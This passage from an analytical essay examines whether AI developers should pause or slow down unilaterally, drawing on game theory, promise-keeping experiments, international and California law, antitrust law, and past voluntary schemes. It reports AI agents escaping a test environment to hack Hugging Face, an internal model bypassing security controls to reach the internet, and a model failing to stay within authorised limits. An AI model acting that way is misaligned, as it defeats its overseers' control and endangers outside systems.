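Scott Barrett studied a similar problem among countries, which no world government can force to join a treaty. In a simplified version of his models, each of ten developers can adopt a precaution that loses it 3.5 but gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A developer that adopts it alone therefore loses 2.5 overall. If four adopt it together, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would then lose by continuing and would stop. A group of five would not last, because a member that left would still get 4 from the other four's precautions, compared with 1.5 if it stayed.

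The stable agreement therefore has four members and produces a total gain of 26 across all ten developers, compared with 65 if all ten joined. If the precaution cost 9.5, all ten would have to join for it to be worthwhile, and the agreement would collapse if any of them left, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett found this pattern more generally in the 1990s: self-enforcing treaties tend to have either few members or little to gain.

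He later argued that a less demanding treaty with many members can be better than a strict one with few. If all ten developers adopted a precaution with half the cost and half the benefit, the total gain would be 32.5, compared with 26 if four adopted the strict version. A developer also saves less by leaving a less demanding agreement, so a milder penalty may be enough to keep everyone in. A 14-day wait observed by every developer could do more good than a 60-day wait observed by only a few, unless the dangers take longer than 14 days to find.

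Treaties often contain minimum-participation clauses, which delay their obligations until enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties to take effect, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This protects early joiners from having to carry out a treaty alone.

If the agreement required all ten developers to join, each would know that refusing would reduce its own gain from 6.5 to nothing. But nine developers could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may expect them to drop the requirement, and refuse to join. A threshold of four is more believable, because three developers would do better to stop than to go ahead without a fourth.

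Anthropic has promised to match its competitors once they all have strong protections. This resembles a clause that takes effect only when every party has joined, so a single careless company can block it. A developer could choose a lower threshold, such as participation by rivals that together own most of the industry's computing power.

### Whether people follow an example

Real people are less selfish than the players in these models. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group. A student always earned the most by keeping everything, but each would get 32 if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

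Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined real payments for one member of each group. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further. Fischbacher and Gächter later tested 140 people and found similar shares, with 55% conditional cooperators and 23% free riders.

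This is good evidence that many people respond to others' restraint, but weaker evidence that they respond to one person's. If one member gives 20 and two give nothing, their average is below 7, and many conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the average. Contributions also tend to decline when people play repeatedly, because those who slightly undercut the others bring the average down.

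Other experiments test leadership directly by having one person choose first. Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden (2003) used a game in which people could profit by investing in something that harmed the whole group. This resembles a reckless AI race more than a game about contributing to a common project does. Followers invested 13% less when a leader had set a good example. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) found that leaders raised contributions to a common project, especially when they could exclude others from the group, which a developer that goes first cannot do to its rivals.

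Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund (2007) tested why people follow a leader's example. The example raised contributions when only the leader knew how valuable the project was, but did not change the total when everyone knew. Followers seemed to learn from the leader's willingness to pay. If AI companies behave similarly, a pause would persuade rivals most when the developer had seen a danger in its own unreleased models that the rivals had not seen. A routine 14-day wait would reveal much less.

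*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers playing a game about AI development responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A leader that chooses the safe option could therefore encourage its rival to do the same, but its lead could also push the rival toward the unsafe option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a model of two states. The state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners.

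*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game, created by Domingos and Han. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a safe move advances a company by 1 while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5. Unsafe moves also raise the company's risk of losing all its winnings. Only that company bears the loss, so the game can't show how people behave when most of the victims would be outsiders.

### Whether people keep promises without sanctions

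A developer's promise can influence a rival only if the rival expects the developer to keep it. In the models, selfish players ignore a promise that nobody enforces. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether real people also ignore such promises.

Player A could end the game, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If trusted, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. B chose without knowing whether A had trusted them. If A trusted B and got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or made an unlucky roll.

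Without messages, 44% of 45 Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% of 42 when B could send A a written message before playing. In a second version, where ending the game paid each player $7, messages raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. The people who promised may already have been more cooperative, so the gap between the groups with and without messages is the better measure of the effect.

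Charness and Dufwenberg explained the effect of promises by guilt. B's promise leads A to expect a roll, and B doesn't want to disappoint A. This explanation fits Scanlon's emphasis on assurance. To support it, they found that Bs who rolled tended to think A had expected it, but people who intend to roll might simply assume that others can predict it.

Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the effect of promises from that of expectations in an experiment with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged messages before learning which of them would choose whether to roll. Vanberg then gave half the choosers a new partner and let them read what that partner had been told by someone else. The partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected a roll. If choosers cared only about expectations, it shouldn't have mattered who had made the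 promise.

Choosers were significantly more likely to keep their own promise than to fulfil a stranger's, although they thought their partners expected about the same in both cases. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. Experimenters in Rome later applied his switching method to Charness and Dufwenberg's game, with 226 students, and got the opposite result. All the choosers in this table had promised someone that they would roll.

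| What the chooser's partner had heard | Rolled in Jena | Rolled in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own promise | 73% | 74% |
| A promise from someone else | 54% | 70% |
| No promise | 52% | 59% |

One possible reason is that the Jena students wrote to each other and could make a deal in which both promised, whereas messages in Rome went only from B to A. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with another 192 students in *Promises or Agreements?* (2022). Choosers kept their promise 59% of the time when their partner had promised too, and 43% when the partner hadn't. Choosers who neither made nor received a promise rolled 25% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from 43%.

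That is a problem for a developer that commits before its rivals, because it is most like someone whose promise nobody has returned. On this evidence, a joint undertaking like the one in Seoul might influence conduct more than policies that companies wrote separately. The evidence doesn't establish that an unreturned promise is less morally binding, because people's behaviour can show how much weight they give a promise but not whether they are right.

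In another follow-up, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment with stricter anonymity and found similar results, so a wish to impress the experimenters probably doesn't explain them. But *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) suggests that the form of a promise matters. A ready-made promise, which players could only send or withhold, had little more effect than no message. People may give less weight to standard wording than to words the sender chose.

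Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that promises affected the people who made them only when the experimenters delivered the promises to the other player. Promises delivered after the other player had decided whether to trust still had some effect, though a smaller one. A private resolution may therefore restrain a company less than a published one.

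The experiments and the models give different results for promises without sanctions, and it is hard to know which are the better guide to how companies behave. The students gave up no more than $4 or €4 to keep their word, and no investor could replace them for doing so. A chief executive may have to give up billions to keep a promise, and may be able to share the blame for breaking it with a board. But the students were anonymous and wouldn't meet the same partner again, while a company has a public reputation and will need its rivals' trust in later negotiations.

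Even the students' rate of promise-keeping would often be too low where everyone's cooperation is necessary. If each of five developers had a 73% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, all five would do so only about 21% of the time.

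## Law: when a voluntary undertaking becomes enforceable

In *Nuclear Tests (Judgment)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because it had publicly said it would. Australia had sued over fallout from French tests in the South Pacific and had promised nothing in return for France's announcement. The judgment is the best-known ruling on how a state can bind itself without an agreement.

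### France's announcements

The first French statements were cautious. In June 1974 the president's office said that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series, and France told New Zealand in a diplomatic note that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Australia's attorney-general objected that France was still reserving the right to continue. But the president then said without qualification that the series would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out the words about the normal course of events, he agreed.

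The Court read these statements together as one undertaking. It held that a state is bound by a declaration if it makes the declaration publicly and intends to be bound. Judges infer that intent from the words and the circumstances. The declaration is binding even if no other state accepts it or replies to it. The obligation rests on good faith, because other states may rely on the declaration. But since the declaration limits the state's freedom, judges should read it narrowly. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen New Zealand's own parallel case. The Court refused because its ruling had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

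The case is weaker evidence about voluntary promises than it first appears. France never took part and never conceded that any rule obliged it to stop testing, so the judges had to infer that it meant to bind itself legally. That inference was also convenient for the Court, because once France was bound, Australia had what it wanted and the Court didn't have to decide whether the tests had been lawful.

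In two cases in 1986, however, the Court found no intention to be bound in the declarations it examined, as the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) notes. The Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, drew up ten principles for such declarations. Under these principles, a declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific and the speaker has authority to commit the state. The Commission also urges great caution in interpreting declarations, including those with no specific addressee. AI companies usually publish their safety policies without naming an addressee.

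### Taking back a declaration

The Court refused to assume that France had reserved an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". The Commission concluded that a state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily, and listed three factors to consider. By analogy, these factors would apply to an AI developer roughly as follows.

| What to consider | How it might apply to a developer |
|---|---|
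| What the declaration itself says about revocation | A clause allowing revisions helps the developer |
| How far those to whom it owes the obligation have relied on it | Some employees might show that they relied on it; most of the public could not |
| Whether circumstances have fundamentally changed | A rival's refusal to join counts for little if the rival had never joined |

The Commission takes its idea of changed circumstances from the law of treaties, where a change normally counts only if the parties didn't foresee it. So a developer normally couldn't excuse itself by citing a danger it knew about when it made its promise, and Hobbes reaches much the same view.

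This is only an analogy, because the Commission's principles cover declarations by states and the Court hears cases only between states. The Court held that France's promise needed nothing in exchange, but a company in San Francisco is subject to American contract law, which usually enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return.

American courts sometimes make an exception for reliance, enforcing a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. An engineer who gave up another job because of a safety policy could try this argument. The developer would point to its revision clause. Even if the engineer won, a court would be more likely to award money than to order a pause.

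### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 comes closer to making a developer's own words enforceable. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law would not apply at all to a company that reached the frontier with less computing power.

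California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The developer chooses most of the framework's content but must then comply with it. If the framework promised a 14-day wait and the developer waited only 10 days, it would break the law.

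The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Even for the smallest company covered, the maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer might make more than the fine by releasing a popular model four days early. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Members of the public can't sue over a developer's noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), though the act lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

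A developer may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification adequate. This is more permissive than the Commission's rule for states, which forbids arbitrary withdrawals.

The act also doesn't specify whether a revision can take effect before the developer publishes it. If it can, a developer could drop its commitment to wait, release the model the same day and explain the change a month later. A court might prevent this by holding that a revision takes effect only once it is published. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 supports that reading, since it requires a developer to publish and comply with the same framework.

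SB 53 makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. But the developer can write one into its framework, and following that exception then complies with the law. Without one, a rival's conduct does not release the developer from its framework unless the developer revises it.

Whether the state can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the act's broad definition of a framework, but a promise that appears only in that policy is less certain to be enforceable.

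Federal law could still displace the act, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes a December 2025 order from President Trump that discourages states from regulating AI. The order threatens SB 53, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

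### Deceptive statements about safety

A developer can also break the law by misdescribing its precautions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. California has a similar law, and its SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 leaves the older remedies in place.

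California is now testing these older laws against OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He also calls the company a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could far exceed SB 53's fines.

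These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. It also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That complaint is a weak defense against the deception claim, because if OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards, it did so regardless of what its rivals were doing. The complaint could be a stronger defense against the claim that OpenAI was careless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

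American courts don't always let an industry set its own standard of care. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that the crews could have avoided with working radios to hear the forecasts. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A developer could likewise be negligent even if its rivals were just as careless.

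Deception law does less to stop a developer from dropping a promise openly. A developer that announces it no longer waits 14 days has corrected what people believe. But the FTC has objected when a change affected people who had already acted on the old promise. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes. The company had told customers that it wouldn't share their personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had already collected. Habryka made a close comparison when he likened Anthropic's rewrite to a website publishing its users' old messages, although an employee who chose a job because of a safety policy isn't a consumer and would need a different legal claim.

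### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

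Signing mainly changes how a company shows its compliance. The Commission checks signatories against the Code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine both groups since August 2, 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

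Meta's refusal to sign therefore doesn't exempt it from the Act or legally excuse the signatories from their duties. Mistral accepted the Seoul commitments but hadn't published a framework when METR compiled its index. It took on a duty to write one when it signed the Code, at least for models powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same document. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the agreement under the Accord name and that its title is the Joint Commitment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* used the Joint Commitment name the next day and listed the same six companies. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative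 Solution* (2026) still used that name two weeks later, which may have made it look like a separate agreement in October.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee, and an internal team to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The controls should cover both training and deployment and keep models from hacking other systems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of these measures sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model.

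Nobody can enforce the accord because Congress hasn't enacted it, no agency has adopted it as a rule and it provides no penalties. A president can bind the United States by declaration under the *Nuclear Tests* ruling, but the ruling doesn't apply to the accord Trump signed because that accord is about what companies will do.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluators can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the faults evaluators find. The accord's signatories have promised to fix faults, but no outsider can make them do it.

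The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could be liable for deception. SB 53 also requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so if the signatories agree on such practices, each will have to explain publicly what it does about them.

### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

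If the six companies went further and agreed that each would wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, they might violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as competitors limiting their output, much like an agreement among oil companies to pump less.

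Courts condemn the plainest agreements of this kind without weighing their benefits, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save one. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making a very similar argument, although the danger may be much greater.

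The legal risk differs between the parts of the full standard.

| Measure | Do competitors have to agree? | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | No | Low |
| Shared safety research | Yes | Moderate; existing law gives joint research partial protection |
| Safety tests that every model must pass before release | Yes | Higher, because failing a test delays a product |
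| Joint limits on computing power or a joint waiting period | Yes | Highest |

The Sherman Act's ban covers agreements, so a developer may decide on its own to wait 60 days, and its rivals may independently copy its policy. A conditional commitment is less clearly legal, because "we will wait if our competitors do" could look like an offer to make an agreement. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, with inviting its only major rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had told investment analysts how the company would end a price war if the rival cooperated. A safety policy has a much better purpose, but a lawyer might still advise a developer against publishing the terms on which it would slow down.

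This complicates Regan's advice to find willing partners and make a plan with them, because competitors who do so may expose themselves to lawsuits. The government could solve this by requiring the wait or by exempting an agreement from antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Aidan Gomez's objection to letting a few companies write the rules suggests that an exemption has risks too.

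A developer can hardly have a duty to enter an illegal agreement. But antitrust law doesn't excuse a developer from taking precautions it could take alone, and it generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation. So if a company says the law prevents it from joining a slowdown, it is still fair to ask whether it supports changing the law.

### Whether enforcement rewards writing less

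SB 53 can punish the more careful of two developers. Suppose one promises in its framework to wait 14 days before releasing a model but waits only 10, while another promises nothing and releases its model at once. The first could face a penalty of up to $1 million, but the second hasn't broken any promise about waiting. A lawyer protecting the first company would tell it to remove the promise or write that it "aims" to wait.

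Anthropic's conduct is partly consistent with this incentive, though one company's case can't establish what the law caused. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in a compliance document separate from its voluntary commitments. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it also dropped its general promise to pause, though Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and gave other reasons. But the same revision committed Anthropic to more disclosure by introducing regular Risk Reports.

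Companies' climate targets provide a comparison. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter of companies with science-based emissions targets didn't plan to publicise them. Commentators have suggested that some feared being accused of exaggeration. But the survey doesn't separate fear of lawsuits from fear of bad publicity, and a company that keeps quiet about a target may still be trying to meet it.

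A developer also cannot write as little as it likes. SB 53 requires it to address all ten topics, so a blank framework would be illegal, though a vague one might be legal. Customers, recruits and regulators may also want firm commitments. These pressures vary between companies and are probably weakest for a developer that has never tried to be known for safety.

A legal minimum would give developers less reason to make vague promises, because they would have to meet it whatever they had promised. The European AI Act already works partly this way. California may follow. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 the state recommended new legislation that would include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Developers would still have a legal reason not to promise more than the minimum, unless the law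 treated an honest failure to meet a higher standard more leniently than a failure to meet the minimum.

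## The record: whether voluntary standards have been kept and followed

Judging by public evidence, the companies that made safety promises to the White House in 2023 have kept them very unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of 30 promised measures at each of 16 companies. It found evidence of 25 at OpenAI, only 4 at Apple, and about 16 on average.

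### Scoring the White House commitments

Most of the eight commitments were too general to verify, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the commitments. For example, the commitment to study AI's risks to society became four questions, including whether the company advances safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children.

A company scored a point if its own published documents showed that it did what the question asked. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and they stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing more about what it already did.

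Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The earlier signatories tended to score higher. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all signed in the first round and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The earlier signatories also build more of the models that the promises were about, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, so the scores don't necessarily show that companies that signed earlier were more serious about their promises.

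The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which matters because a stolen model can end up with someone who takes no precautions. They averaged 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points between them, and the other eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. Missing evidence is therefore a stronger sign of a broken promise under that commitment than under the other seven.

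| Promise | What silence suggests |
|---|---|
| Report a model's limitations publicly | The company probably broke the promise, because publishing was what it promised |
| Offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws | Probably no such scheme, since outsiders need to know about it |
| Share information about risks with governments | Little, because the company may not be free to disclose what it shared |
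| Guard model weights against theft | Little, because describing the defences could help a thief |

Some of the zeros may not be breaches. The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that never trained such a model had to do little to comply. Wang and colleagues also think it was a mistake to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to secure model weights.

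High scores also rest on what companies say about themselves, and alone they can show that a company's conduct matched its promise but not that the promise made any difference. A company that tested its models for dangerous uses in 2024 might have done so without promising anything. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

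### Chemical companies inside and outside a scheme

The chemical industry has a much longer record with voluntary standards that only some companies have joined. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's reputation collapsed. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Many chemical companies didn't belong to the association, so they didn't have to follow the codes.

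Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic emissions for about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996 to estimate how much each one polluted relative to others of its size and type. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and they then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

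King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short. The models of unenforced pledges would predict this result. But even a large comparison like this can't rule out every other difference between the two groups as an explanation.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study the same year, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. One possible explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI standard might work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its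 models, than against those that mainly hurt other people.

Responsible Care also gives a reason not to judge rivals by which schemes they have joined, since a non-member may be more careful than a member. A developer that wants to excuse itself by pointing to a rival outside the regime needs evidence of how that rival behaves.

### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists had more success in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that an altered bacterium might spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off one of his own experiments after colleagues objected. That July, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

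The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium. He was its main organiser, so he isn't a neutral witness, but no clear violation seems to have come to light.

Berg's example supports going first. He held back before he had any assurance that others would, and several of the letter's signatories were among the people best placed to do the experiments they wanted to stop. Their concern was easier to believe because they were giving up a head start.

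It was also much easier for biologists to stop than it would be for AI companies.

| | Responsible Care | DNA moratorium | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Well over a hundred companies | A fairly small field of mostly academic scientists | A handful of leading companies, with others close behind |
| What restraint could cost | Money spent on cleaner and safer plants | Mainly the credit for a discovery | Customers, staff and investment on a very large scale |
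| How long it had to last | Indefinitely | About seven months | Weeks so far |
| Sanctions | Almost none in the period King and Lenox studied | No formal penalty, but trouble publishing or winning grants | Little beyond bad publicity for ending a pause early |

A scientist who broke the moratorium in secret would have gained little, because the rewards came from publishing, but an AI company can profit from a model without revealing how or when it trained it.

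The biologists also found restraint harder once there was more to gain. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified for such work. They destroyed the results and started again. The rules they broke came after the moratorium, but the episode suggests that scientists kept to the moratorium in 1974 partly because there was no commercial race.

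### The calls to slow down in September 2026

AI companies were already in such a race when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all expressed support within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

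Amodei limited his proposed slowdown to the lead that companies in democracies had over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, arguing that Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart in China. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they had been angling for favourable regulation.

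The statements of September 12 are weak evidence of what these companies would do, because a company can endorse an essay without giving anything up. Their conduct over the next three months is better evidence, though OpenAI and Anthropic had very different reasons for holding back.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had begun to limit its training before Amodei's essay. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

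A wider pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

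OpenAI stopped on these occasions because it had trouble controlling its own systems. These cases are good examples of a developer meeting its duty not to endanger people, even while rivals carried on. They are less useful for predicting whether a company would wait if its own models seemed safe and the only reason to slow down was the pace of the whole industry.

OpenAI said on November 30 that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The article reports no figure for that cost. By then OpenAI had already resumed releasing frontier models. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, about seven weeks after the news that GPT-6.1 had been shelved, according to Rojas's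 *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for helping to improve AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. So its restraint in the autumn delayed more capable models and may have made them safer, but it did not stop the company from releasing them.

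### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, which makes it closer to the case that divides philosophers.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay for safety and security work. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei says the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the concern about stolen models was at least partly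 sincere.

But the delay is limited. It does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described earlier setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". The company had kept updating its most capable models until shortly before the pause, so at the end of November the pause had yet to cause much loss that outsiders could measure.

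The 14-day wait is even harder to assess. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to help build more capable models, but may use it for safety, alignment and security work once it has cleared the model for internal use. The next major model won't begin pre-training until January at the earliest, so the wait may not get a serious test until well into 2027.

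That exemption is sensible, since the wait is supposed to give people time to make AI safer. But a better method for getting a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic will decide which research qualifies. Its embedded evaluators could help by checking how staff use the new model during those two weeks.

Amodei's own figures suggest that Anthropic can withstand the six-week delay. Mathur reports him as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between about 12% and 23% of that lead over China. It is a larger share of the gap between American companies, so OpenAI or Google is more likely than DeepSeek to benefit from the delay.

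The 90-day legal minimum Amodei wants would use up the American lead over China faster than a 14-day wait. If every American company waited 90 days with each new generation of models and lost the full 90 days each time, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. The actual loss would be smaller because people could continue their research with older models. Still, a 14-day wait is easy to defend on Amodei's terms, while the case for a unilateral 90-day wait with every model would depend much more on what Chinese developers did.

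### What rivals did meanwhile

Other companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Meta launched a new family of models on October 12 and said they could compete at the frontier. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. It announced the latest, Neon, on November 18 in Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

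| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Releases and plans |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October | | Google's first Gemini 4 model; Meta's new family |
| November 17 and 18 | | GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI; Gemini 4 Neon from Google |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its delay, its halt to general releases and its 14-day wait | |
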